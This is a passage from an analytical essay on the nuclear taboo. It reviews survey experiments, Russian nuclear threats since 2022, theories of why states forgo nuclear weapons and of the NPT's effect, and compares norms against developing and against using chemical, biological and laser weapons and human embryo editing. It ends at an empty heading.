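In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment with changes to the questions. They found that most Americans think it is wrong to target civilians, and that support for the bombing falls when people are prompted to consider law and ethics. They argue that the original questions led respondents to think about saving soldiers and little else. Sagan and Valentino could answer that a real president arguing for a nuclear attack would frame the choice the same way.

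Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein's *Greater Goods* (2020) argues that many people who support nuclear use do so because of their moral beliefs, such as the belief that an enemy deserves punishment or that one's first duty is to one's own people. This challenges the assumption that supporters have put morality aside. If the argument is right, a campaign that simply calls nuclear weapons immoral will not persuade these supporters, because they already think their position is moral.

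Michal Smetana and several co-authors have extended the experiments beyond the United States. He and Michal Onderco surveyed Russians about a hypothetical war with NATO in the Baltic and found a strong aversion to using nuclear weapons. That is encouraging, but people's answers about a hypothetical war may change under wartime propaganda.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the scenarios leave out. In the Iran experiment, the attack is certain to work, and nobody retaliates or breaks an alliance over it. The risk of retaliation and broken alliances helped keep Eisenhower and Nixon from using the bomb. Removing these risks isolates the moral inhibition, which appears to be not very strong for many Americans, but the results don't show how the same people would react in a crisis, when allies and rival politicians would be warning them about the consequences.

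Sagan and Valentino have since tried to include that argument. In a 2025 study, *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, they showed people competing messages for and against nuclear use, as in a real debate. Most messages had only limited effects, and counterarguments largely cancelled them out, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, a summary from CISAC, the Stanford center that Sagan co-directs. The exception was the warning that American use could encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which still reduced support for nuclear use after people had read the counterargument. Moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects.

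This result favors Paul's tradition over Tannenwald's taboo, at least among the American public. But CISAC says that a message changes minds partly by offering information people have not considered. Almost everyone has heard that nuclear weapons kill innocent people, and those persuaded by this may have opposed using them before the experiment began. A familiar moral argument could therefore matter a great deal to public opinion and still have little effect in an experiment.

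### Do the surveys predict what leaders do?

Public opinion has so far been a poor guide to leaders' decisions about nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration was more willing to use them than the public was. More recently the public has seemed more willing than its leaders. U.S. officials dismissed nuclear options in the 1991 Gulf War, but about 25 years later roughly half of Americans said they would destroy an Iranian city.

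Leaders have reasons for caution that survey respondents don't. They hear from allies and generals, they will have to live with the result, and their advisers may refuse to go along, as Nixon had reason to fear. Still, the surveys suggest that public disapproval is a weaker barrier than it looked. A president who had already decided to use a nuclear weapon, and who could say that it would save American troops, might well have majority support for a time.

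### Threats since 2022

On 3 January 2022 the five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognizes jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Within days he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. That September, as his army lost ground, he said he would use all available means to defend Russian territory and that he was not bluffing. He also said the United States had set a precedent by using nuclear weapons against Japan. In 2024 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said there had been a genuine risk in the autumn of 2022 that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons.

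The reaction came from Russia's partners as well as its enemies. In October 2022 India's defense minister, Rajnath Singh, told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to the nuclear option. In November President Xi Jinping, meeting the German chancellor, called on other countries to oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Europe. That month the G20, to which Russia belongs, declared that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". This went further than the taboo Tannenwald describes, which does not forbid threats.

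Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but it is hard to say why. American officials had privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and a small warhead would have done limited damage to Ukrainian troops, who were widely dispersed. Putin said in October 2022 that using one in Ukraine would make no sense, politically or militarily. China and India also had practical reasons to object, since a successful nuclear attack would have encouraged their neighbors to seek nuclear weapons. Still, they chose to object in public, and Putin had to consider what they thought.

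Nuclear threats have nonetheless become more ordinary. In November 2024 Russia lowered the threshold for nuclear use stated in its doctrine. Western governments delayed sending some arms to Ukraine partly because they feared escalation, and other states are likely to imitate threats that work.

If a state broke the taboo, the response would affect whether the taboo survived. Retaliating with nuclear weapons might restore deterrence, but it would also mean treating them as a normal instrument of war. Sanctions, isolation and a conventional military response would do more to preserve the belief that nobody should use them. In Russia's case, China and India would have had great influence over whether such a response worked, because they were buying much of its oil.

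The prospect of renewed nuclear testing also strains the taboo. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States had last set off a nuclear explosion in 1992. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests. Testing does not violate the taboo, because a test attacks nobody, but the long halt in explosive testing has helped to set nuclear weapons apart from ordinary ones, which governments test all the time.

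The 2026 war with Iran is closer to Sagan and Valentino's scenario than any other conflict since they wrote it. Trump said publicly that he would not use a nuclear weapon, giving up the ambiguity that Bush's officials had maintained in 1991, but he had earlier dismissed the weapon as unnecessary rather than wrong. He also did not have to choose, as the experiment's respondents did, between sparing an Iranian city and saving the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

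## Why do most states go without nuclear weapons?

Only nine governments can decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The others have, at most, had to decide whether to build them, and nearly all have gone without. If a moral norm explains this, stigma can attach to owning nuclear weapons as well as to using them. But a country may also go without them because it doesn't need them, because an ally forbids them, or because an enemy would attack before they were ready.

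Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that have at least explored a nuclear weapons program since the late 1930s. Seventeen started a program, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. The other 21 never got the bomb, though seven of them had started a program. Not all of them stopped willingly. Iraq, for example, lost its program to the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

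These numbers are approximate because governments hide such programs and scholars disagree about what counts as one. A notice from the co-publisher of Bleek's paper gives sixteen programs instead of seventeen. Jo and Gartzke, who compiled another dataset, list Australia and Egypt as never having had a program. They treat Australia's work in the 1950s as part of a British project and think Egypt's ambitions never became a program.

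Most states could not have built a bomb, so their lack of one needs little explanation. But *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) cites an estimate that about thirty countries already had the industry and expertise to build one in a crash program.

### Three models

Scott Sagan compared three explanations for why states build or forgo nuclear weapons. In his security model, a state that faces a nuclear-armed rival must either build its own weapons or find an ally that has them. A state will go without if it faces no serious threat or trusts its ally, and will reconsider if the threat grows or the ally becomes unreliable. The NPT is useful in this model because each state would like to be the only nuclear power in its region but will settle for a region that has none. The five recognized nuclear powers' promise to disarm hardly matters in this model, because keeping it would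 not make other states safer.

The domestic politics model concerns the people who gain from a weapons program, such as nuclear scientists, parts of the armed forces, and politicians in need of a popular cause. Sagan's main example is India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, ten years after its rival China. He argues that a government acting mainly out of fear would have rushed to build a bomb or sought a firm guarantee from a nuclear power, but India did neither. Prime Minister Shastri thought a bomb cost too much, while Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy commission, lobbied for one. Bhabha's successor opposed nuclear explosives and stopped the preparations.

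Indira Gandhi approved India's 1974 nuclear test during a recession, with riots in several regions and her popularity at a low. Her defense minister reportedly learned of the final decision only ten days before the explosion. Public support for her rose by a third within a month. This is good evidence that the test helped her politically, though Sagan concedes that nobody knows why she approved it.

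The domestic politics model predicts that programs end when governments change, whether or not the outside threat changes. Either domestic politics or a reduced outside threat could explain South Africa's disarmament. President de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that his country had built six bombs to deter Soviet expansion in southern Africa and had given them up because the danger had passed. But he asked for a report on dismantling them in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His government also burned the program's records before revealing the program. Sagan infers that white leaders feared what would happen if the African National Congress inherited the weapons. But the 1988 agreement on Namibia's independence had already made South Africa safer, so the timing does not settle the question.

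In the norms model, a weapon is partly a symbol, like a money-losing national airline that leaders think a modern state ought to have. Sagan's example is France. When a strategist sent President de Gaulle a book on French nuclear doctrine, he replied that the only important question was "Will France remain France?" The French government started secret weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype the following May, before the Suez crisis of 1956, which the standard explanation says led France to build the bomb by showing it could not rely on the United States. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several other European countries with the necessary technology faced a similar Soviet threat and did not build the bomb.

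Sagan thinks that because of the NPT, a nuclear test, which brought a country prestige in the 1960s, marked it as an outlaw by the 1990s. Sauer and Reveraert agree that the treaty came to stigmatize states that stayed outside it or broke its rules. If the norms model is right, states should continue to go without nuclear weapons even as the threats they face worsen, at least for a while, but their restraint should weaken when the great powers act as though nuclear weapons were essential to their own safety.

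Sagan concludes that each model explains some cases well and others badly. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, replies that politics and norms matter but that security considerations shape both. That may be true, but the claim becomes difficult to test if any influence on policy counts as an indirect security consideration. Sagan complains that scholars too often start from a decision about the bomb and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it, and the same criticism could apply to scholars who work backwards to a norm.

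### Allies and enemies

American protection does not seem enough to explain why allies of the United States went without nuclear weapons, though it is the simplest security explanation. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, points out that twelve of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. They included South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany, even though all three hosted large contingents of American troops and American nuclear weapons.

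In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that a protector can keep an ally from building nuclear weapons by making its protection conditional. An ally can never be sure that its protector will still be there in twenty years, so it has reason to want both the protection and a bomb of its own. The protector must therefore threaten to leave if the ally builds the bomb and promise to stay if it does not. The more the ally depends on its protector militarily, the more effective the threat is.

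In *Atomic Assurance*, Alexander Lanoszka finds that economic or technological dependence did more than coercion to stop weapons programs, and that American conventional forces stationed nearby did the most to reassure allies, according to *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka’s Atomic Assurance*, published by the Dutch research center HCSS. In 1975 and 1976 the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. It threatened both the alliance and the loans for South Korea's reactors, so either coercion or dependence could explain that episode.

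In Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's strategic theory, a state builds the bomb only if it is willing and has the opportunity. A state has little to gain from a bomb if a powerful ally faces all the same serious threats and can deal with them. A weak state with no protector may have much to gain, but its enemy can attack before the weapon is finished. The theory helps explain why so few states have the bomb without assuming that any state thinks having it is wrong.

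Preventive attacks on nuclear programs are rare, but they may persuade other governments that a program is too dangerous to start. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In June 2025 the United States struck three of Iran's main nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Such attacks may also convince governments that it is dangerous to stop a program halfway. After the 1981 bombing, Iraq put much more money and many more people into a secret program.

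### Coalitions that want foreign trade

Etel Solingen's theory belongs to the domestic politics model, but it also explains why economic pressure works on some governments and not others. She argues that leaders who depend on banks, exporters and finance ministries avoid nuclear weapons programs because these supporters want foreign markets and cheap credit. Leaders who depend on protected industries, the military and nationalist voters have less to lose from isolation.

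Argentina and Brazil show how domestic politics can lead states to forgo nuclear weapons. Both had nuclear programs in the 1970s that might eventually have produced weapons, and in 1990 they jointly renounced them. As Sagan notes, Argentina had lost the Falklands War to a nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, which should have made the bomb more attractive if security were all that mattered. But civilian governments, backed by the liberalizing coalitions Solingen describes, had since replaced military ones in both countries.

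Her later book, *Nuclear Logics* (2007), applies the theory to East Asia, where export-led economies mostly went without the bomb, and the Middle East, where several inward-looking regimes pursued it. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for protection as well as trade, and it is hard to say which their leaders were more afraid of losing.

### Approval and self-image

*Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), by Maria Rost Rublee, treats the NPT as a social environment in which governments influence one another. She distinguishes three ways this can lead to restraint. Officials may be persuaded, so that they no longer want the bomb. They may conform, still wanting it but caring more about winning approval or avoiding the shame of being an outcast. Or they may identify with another country or group and act as it does.

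A government that goes without nuclear weapons only to conform may reconsider once other governments stop disapproving, whereas one that has been persuaded should not. The two behave identically as long as the disapproval lasts, so they are hard to tell apart. Tannenwald faced the same difficulty with American presidents.

Jacques Hymans instead looks at individual leaders in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006). He argues that the typical government doesn't want the bomb badly enough to take such a momentous step. The exceptions are leaders he calls oppositional nationalists, who see their country as naturally at odds with an enemy and as that enemy's equal or superior. Their fear and pride together make the bomb seem necessary. Hymans classified leaders by analyzing their speeches. His cases include Pierre Mendès France, the prime minister who authorized French research on the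 bomb in 1954.

Hymans's theory explains why the bomb has spread slowly even though many countries could build it, since leaders of this kind rarely come to power. Hymans also doubts that Argentina's military rulers wanted a bomb at all. If he is right, neither Solingen's coalitions nor the NPT deserves much credit for stopping them. His theory is weaker at explaining programs that continued under leaders with very different temperaments.

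### Sweden

Sweden began military nuclear research in 1945, and in 1954 its supreme commander publicly called for nuclear weapons. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb. At the end of the 1950s the government put off the decision but allowed research on protection against nuclear attack. Scientists also learned a good deal about building weapons from this research. By the mid-1960s the project was losing support, and Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

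The norms explanation emphasizes the campaign and the change in Swedish public opinion, which went from fairly evenly divided in the 1950s to clearly opposed a decade later. Swedish diplomats, most famously Alva Myrdal, were also working for disarmament in Geneva, which would have been awkward if their government had been building a bomb. *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region* (Brodén, Jonter and Rosengren, 2025) traces the history of this advocacy in Sweden and its neighbors.

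Explanations based on alliances may apply even to Sweden, which was officially neutral. Its military leaders privately expected Western help in a war, and an American policy paper of 1960 said the United States should be prepared to give it. The United States also offered cheap enriched uranium for reactors under inspection, which made an uninspected Swedish fuel supply look expensive and unnecessary. Air force and navy officers also realized that the bomb would take money from aircraft and ships.

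Choosing between the readings depends on whether the officers lost interest before or after political opposition made a bomb impossible. The dates suggest that the opposition and the officers' loss of interest both mattered, at different times. The opposition was strongest in the late 1950s, when the armed forces still wanted the weapon, and it prevented a decision in favor. By the time the government might have returned to the question, cost and expected American help had weakened the military case.

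Sweden has since been unusually open about its nuclear past. When new rules were about to give international inspectors more information about every country's nuclear activities, Sweden's nuclear regulator commissioned a historical survey of its own country's program, according to SKI's *Making a historical survey of a state's nuclear ambitions*. A state might do this if it had come to see the program as over.

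### West Germany

It is hard to attribute Konrad Adenauer's nuclear restraint to a norm against possession. In 1954 he promised that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but he did not promise to do without them. In 1957 his government began secret talks with France and Italy about producing them together, and de Gaulle ended the plan after he took power in 1958. In April 1957 Adenauer publicly described small nuclear weapons as little more than a further development of artillery. His religious objection to using nuclear weapons, which Dulles cited the next month, may still have been sincere.

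Nuclear weapons faced moral opposition within West Germany. Eighteen leading physicists responded to Adenauer's remark by declaring that they would take no part in making or testing them, and mass protests followed in 1958. The protests were mostly against stationing American nuclear weapons in the country, which went ahead anyway.

The evidence for American pressure is stronger. Gerzhoy studies West Germany from 1954 to 1969, and Miller thinks he convincingly shows that American threats and assurances forced German leaders to back away from nuclear weapons. The United States had hundreds of thousands of troops in the country and gave German forces physical access to American nuclear weapons. In the 1960s it also proposed a Multilateral Force, a nuclear fleet that NATO allies would run jointly. When President Johnson dropped the idea, Bonn's interest in a bomb revived. This is the most useful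 evidence in the case, because leaders who had accepted a norm against possession would have had no reason to change their minds when the United States withdrew an offer.

Miller also sees a weakness in Debs and Monteiro's theory. West Germany's only serious threat was the Soviet Union, and the United States shared that threat fully, so by their theory West Germany should not have wanted the bomb. Gerzhoy can explain why it did, but not why German leaders failed to foresee American pressure. Miller argues that they did not foresee it because the United States did not become known for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s.

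The Soviet Union was another constraint. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) argues that West Germany's vulnerability to a Soviet preventive attack shaped the whole alliance. Eisenhower wanted to bring American troops home and let the Europeans balance Soviet power themselves. But the allies knew Moscow might attack while they were building up their strength, so they worked to keep the Americans in place. If so, the troops that reassured West Germany also gave the United States leverage over it, because the United States could threaten to withdraw them.

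West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 under a new chancellor, Willy Brandt, and ratified it in 1975. When Germany reunified in 1990, it renounced nuclear weapons again. By then a norm against them may have mattered more, but American troops were still there, so the effects of the norm and the American presence are no easier to separate in the later decades.

### Ukraine

Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Some prominent realists, political scientists who explain states' behavior by power and security, argued that it needed them against Russia. Public support for keeping them rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993. But in November 1994 Ukraine's parliament voted overwhelmingly to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and by June 1996 the weapons were gone.

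The security explanation is that Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons because Ukrainians did not see Russia as an enemy to be deterred and American assurances made the weapons less necessary. That explanation should also include Moscow's control of the launch codes, which left Ukraine with warheads but no working deterrent. Ukraine would have needed money and time to make one.

Sagan gives more weight to the NPT. In July 1990, while Ukraine was still part of the Soviet Union, its parliament declared sovereignty and promised not to accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. The declaration passed by 355 votes to 4, largely because renouncing the weapons was a way to act independently of Moscow. But the promise put anyone who later wanted to keep them on the defensive, and even hawkish analysts tended to argue for keeping them only temporarily. Keeping them would also have put Ukraine in bad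 company, since the most recent countries to seek the bomb were Iraq, Iran and North Korea. The treaty also made it easier for Western governments to threaten economic penalties together, and for Ukraine to take American money for dismantlement without seeming to sell its weapons.

In *Interpreting the Bomb*, Sinovets and Budjeryn reconstructed the debate in Kyiv from Ukrainian and American archives and interviews. They found that thinking about deterrence was "conspicuously lacking", though American leaders assumed that Ukraine wanted the weapons to deter Russia. This weakens the security explanation, because a government that gave up the bomb after weighing the Russian threat should have left records of doing so. But it is not evidence of moral objection either.

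How much the norm mattered depends on whether Ukraine would have received the same threats and offers without the NPT, which Sagan admits we cannot know. He thinks that without the treaty, Ukraine would have looked like France or China if it kept its weapons, instead of like Iraq. The norm seems to have mattered more here than in West Germany, but it worked more through status and money than through revulsion. Link and Phelan's condition that stigmatizers must be powerful was easily met, since the United States and its allies were telling an indebted new country which states it would resemble.

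### Does the NPT restrain anyone?

According to Knox and Squassoni (2021), 57 states had joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty by the end of 1970, and 191 belong to it today. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that in fifty years only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

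This record does not show that the treaty caused the restraint, because governments choose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes several kinds of member. Some never wanted the bomb and joined gladly, since membership gave them access to nuclear technology and required no sacrifice. Others wanted it but joined under pressure and then found that inspections made a secret program too difficult. In others, a later government regretted joining but feared that leaving would reveal its plans. Only the reluctant members are evidence that the treaty restrains states, but they have good reason to pretend that they never wanted the bomb.

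Researchers cannot assign treaty membership at random, as a good experiment would. Of thirteen earlier statistical studies, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. So few states have built nuclear weapons that dating one program differently can change the result.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce the selection problem in a 2016 study. They used each country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. Such countries should have had a similar interest in the bomb, so any remaining difference between them could be credited to the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a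 member had a 1.14 percent chance.

That is nearly a sixfold difference, and it is the best estimate available. This estimate assumes that the two groups did not differ in some way the data missed, such as a secret wish for the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, which is reassuring. But a secret wish for the bomb might be that large, since it is a strong reason both to refuse the treaty and to start a program.

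Even if the estimate is right, it measures the treaty as a whole, including inspections, technical help and the threat of sanctions. Miller's research on American sanctions suggests that governments that depended on the United States stopped starting nuclear weapons programs once they expected punishment, so much of the sanctions' effect came from the threat alone. In a statistical model, that effect could easily be mistaken for an effect of the treaty or of a norm.

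### When guarantees weaken

The explanations predict different responses from allies if American protection becomes less reliable. Allies that went without the bomb because they felt safe, or because Washington could threaten to leave, would have less reason to do so. They would feel less safe, and the threat would matter less if Washington seemed likely to leave anyway. Allies that went without it because of trade would hesitate as long as sanctions seemed likely. Those that had come to believe that acquiring the bomb is wrong would look for other ways to defend themselves.

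Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the question urgent. In *It's the bomb*, Wilson describes the widespread argument that Russia would not have invaded if Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons. That argument is weaker than it sounds because Moscow held the launch codes. Other governments could still conclude that security assurances on paper are unreliable, and Wilson thinks several have done so without much critical thought.

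In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should pursue opportunities related to nuclear weapons, and Wilson reports that Poland has since begun talking about its own program. Most of the European discussion, however, has been about relying on another country's nuclear weapons. On 2 March 2026 President Macron said France would enlarge its arsenal, and Britain and France are considering extending their protection to neighboring countries. This is close to what the security model would predict, since threatened states would be replacing a doubtful protector with a new one. Extending this protection would leave the norm against new nuclear-armed states intact but make nuclear weapons more important to European defense.

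Germany had an earlier debate about acquiring nuclear weapons after Donald Trump's election in 2016, when some commentators said the country could no longer rely on the United States. Kühn and Volpe (2017) argued in *Keine Atombombe, Bitte* that Germany should not go nuclear. Germany did not start a weapons program, but the American security guarantee survived Trump's first term, so the episode does not show what Germany would do without it.

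South Korea is the harder test because it faces a nuclear-armed enemy across its border. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew worse. Three months later he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT, and the United States agreed to consult it more closely on nuclear planning. Gerzhoy describes a similar bargain. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans favored building the bomb, so the country's restraint cannot depend on public revulsion at having one.

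South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders have been much less enthusiastic than the public about acquiring nuclear weapons. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has rejected the idea, pointing to the sanctions that would follow. His reason fits Solingen's theory better than Rublee's account of persuasion, although sanctions are likely only because many governments still treat a new nuclear-armed state as an offender. Farago warns the United States not to rely on norms alone to restrain allies that face growing nuclear threats. The South Korean public no longer objects to the bomb, and the government's restraint now depends on how other countries would respond.

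## Is building a technology harder to stigmatize than using it?

Building a dangerous technology is usually harder to stigmatize than using it, because building is easier to hide, excuse and define as something else. For much of the twentieth century, armies made and stored poison gas while condemning anyone who used it first. Similarly, a majority of South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, though most of the world considers using them wrong.

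### Why a norm against building is weaker

Building a forbidden weapon may be harder to stigmatize than using it because building is easier to hide. A government can't easily hide its use of a weapon from the enemy, but it can develop one indoors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests and covered only those that everyone could detect.

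Development also lacks the clear line that separates use from non-use. A weapons program grows gradually out of ordinary research, and people working on it can honestly disagree about when it became a weapons program. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study of past attempts to limit weapons, finds that simple rules such as "no gas" hold up better than ambiguous ones.

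Reciprocity also works less well against building a weapon than against using it. No outside authority enforces agreements between states, so states generally keep them because they expect others to copy a violation, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). An army that uses gas can expect gas in return within days. But a government cannot respond to a program it doesn't know about or reward restraint it cannot see. Suspicion alone may lead it to start its own program. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons program, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

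Much dangerous knowledge also has peaceful uses. Daley, a computer scientist at Western University in Canada, points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector trying to find out which may have to see commercial secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. Missile silos are easier to monitor because they are visible to satellites and have no civilian purpose. The overlap also makes the work harder to stigmatize, since a scientist who works on germs can describe it as medicine, and the description may be true.

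Finally, development is harder to stigmatize than use because it often has no victims. Photographs of gassed soldiers or civilians make the case against gas without much argument. Someone who objects to a laboratory has to ask people to imagine victims and to accept that its work will eventually cause the harm. Shaming the first user of a weapon can still discourage the next one. But if a technology could do irreversible harm the first time it escaped or failed, people would have to condemn it before it had harmed anyone.

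These difficulties are smaller when development itself is visible and hurts people, as nuclear tests in the atmosphere did.

### Legro's three criteria

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, judged a norm's strength by its specificity, durability and concordance. Specificity is how clearly the norm defines what it forbids. Durability is how long it has lasted and how well it has survived violations, including whether violators suffered consequences. Concordance is how widely governments affirm it, for example in treaties and diplomatic statements.

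A norm against use tends to be specific, and it has more chances to become durable, because violations happen in public and other governments have to respond. A norm against development is usually less specific and less durable. If nobody has built the technology yet, the norm has no record of surviving violations. If somebody is building it in secret, the norm may look durable for years while it is being violated. Concordance is easier for a development norm to achieve than specificity or durability, because a government can easily condemn a weapon it doesn't want, or one it intends to build anyway.

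Legro's own results are a reason to use these scores with care. He applied them to rules from before the Second World War on submarine attacks against merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and chemical weapons. The scores did not predict well which rules would hold, and Legro found that each military's preferred way of fighting was a better guide. The submarine rules were precise and the main naval powers had accepted them, yet Germany, Britain and the United States all abandoned them during the war. Scharre and Lamberth blame practical difficulty, since commanders found they could not follow the rules and still use submarines effectively. Either explanation implies that a clear and widely accepted norm can fail when militaries badly want what it forbids.

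### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their production. Several governments, including those of France, Britain and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which gave them a publicly acceptable reason to keep stocks. In the 1930s Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, both against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that "the fear of enemy reprisal", not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. The general restraint in Europe during the Second World War and the Italian and Japanese exceptions both fit that view.

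Moving from a ban on using poison gas to a ban on possessing it took 68 years. In the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and then against its own Kurdish population, killing thousands at Halabja in March 1988. Other governments did little at the time, but the attacks made the treaty talks in Geneva more urgent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would give up using gas, even in retaliation, once a treaty took effect. Protective suits had made gas less useful against a modern army, and the United States had just won the Gulf War without it.

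The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons, according to HDIAC, an American military information center. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects declared stockpiles and ordinary chemical plants. In July 2023, OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States had destroyed the world's last declared chemical munition. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 metric tonnes of chemical weapons, and 193 states had joined the convention.

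That total covers only what governments declared. The OPCW and many governments have accused Russia and Syria of holding secret stocks and using them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over its declared stocks, but its air force used sarin again in 2017. Chemical weapons are still the best example of a norm against use expanding to cover possession, though this happened after the great powers had mostly lost interest in the weapons, and with inspectors to check compliance.

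### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 directly banned development, production and stockpiling. Members may not hold germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, so the same flask can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it. The ban's specificity is therefore low on Legro's criteria, although nearly every state has joined.

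President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that an American program would encourage poorer countries to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that sponsored the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and kept its official documents, but it expanded its own program in the years after signing. It hid much of the program inside Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical organization that employed tens of thousands of people.

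In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible for years. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

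The Soviet government's secrecy about its weapons program does not by itself show that the norm had force. Secrecy is sometimes read as a sign of shame, but a government would also hide such a program to preserve its military advantage or prevent other states from responding. Whatever the motive, the stigma did not stop thousands of trained biologists and doctors from taking part.

Governments tried to add inspections to the treaty in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to the technology and partly to ordinary disputes over trade secrets, biodefense and export controls. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a formal verification regime as politically unattainable after decades of negotiation, and predicts that software would be even harder to verify.

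### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army had used one in battle, though a Chinese company was already advertising a model at arms fairs, and the United States cancelled one of its own laser projects that month. The International Committee of the Red Cross had argued for years that deliberately blinding soldiers was cruel beyond any military need. Scharre and Lamberth say the ban has worked "remarkably well to date".

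The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans using or transferring these lasers, but not developing or storing them. It also allows lasers that dazzle temporarily and range-finders that might blind somebody by accident. Armies therefore kept nearly everything they wanted from lasers and gave up a weapon that offered little they could not get from a rifle. The protocol is often cited as proof that governments can stop a weapon before it exists. It is good evidence that people can stigmatize a use before it happens, but weaker evidence that they can stigmatize development.

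### Cloned and edited babies

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within a year a UNESCO declaration and a European protocol had condemned the cloning of human beings, and many countries passed laws against it. Talks on a worldwide treaty failed because governments that opposed cloning babies disagreed about cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. Nobody is known to have cloned a child, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

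Human cloning would be risky for the child and few people want it, so the restraint is not surprising. Editing the genes of embryos has more appeal because parents want to spare their children disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He seems to have expected praise. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the experiment crazy, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. China later made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos.

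The reaction was so quick partly because He Jiankui had crossed a line that other researchers had already drawn. Chinese scientists had published work on editing human embryos in 2015, and Britain licensed such research the following year on the condition that the embryos not be used to start a pregnancy. Researchers could develop the technique in a dish, which was controversial but permitted, without using it to create a child. He's experiment became a scandal involving two identifiable children. The permitted research has continued to make the forbidden step easier. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

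### Mirror bacteria

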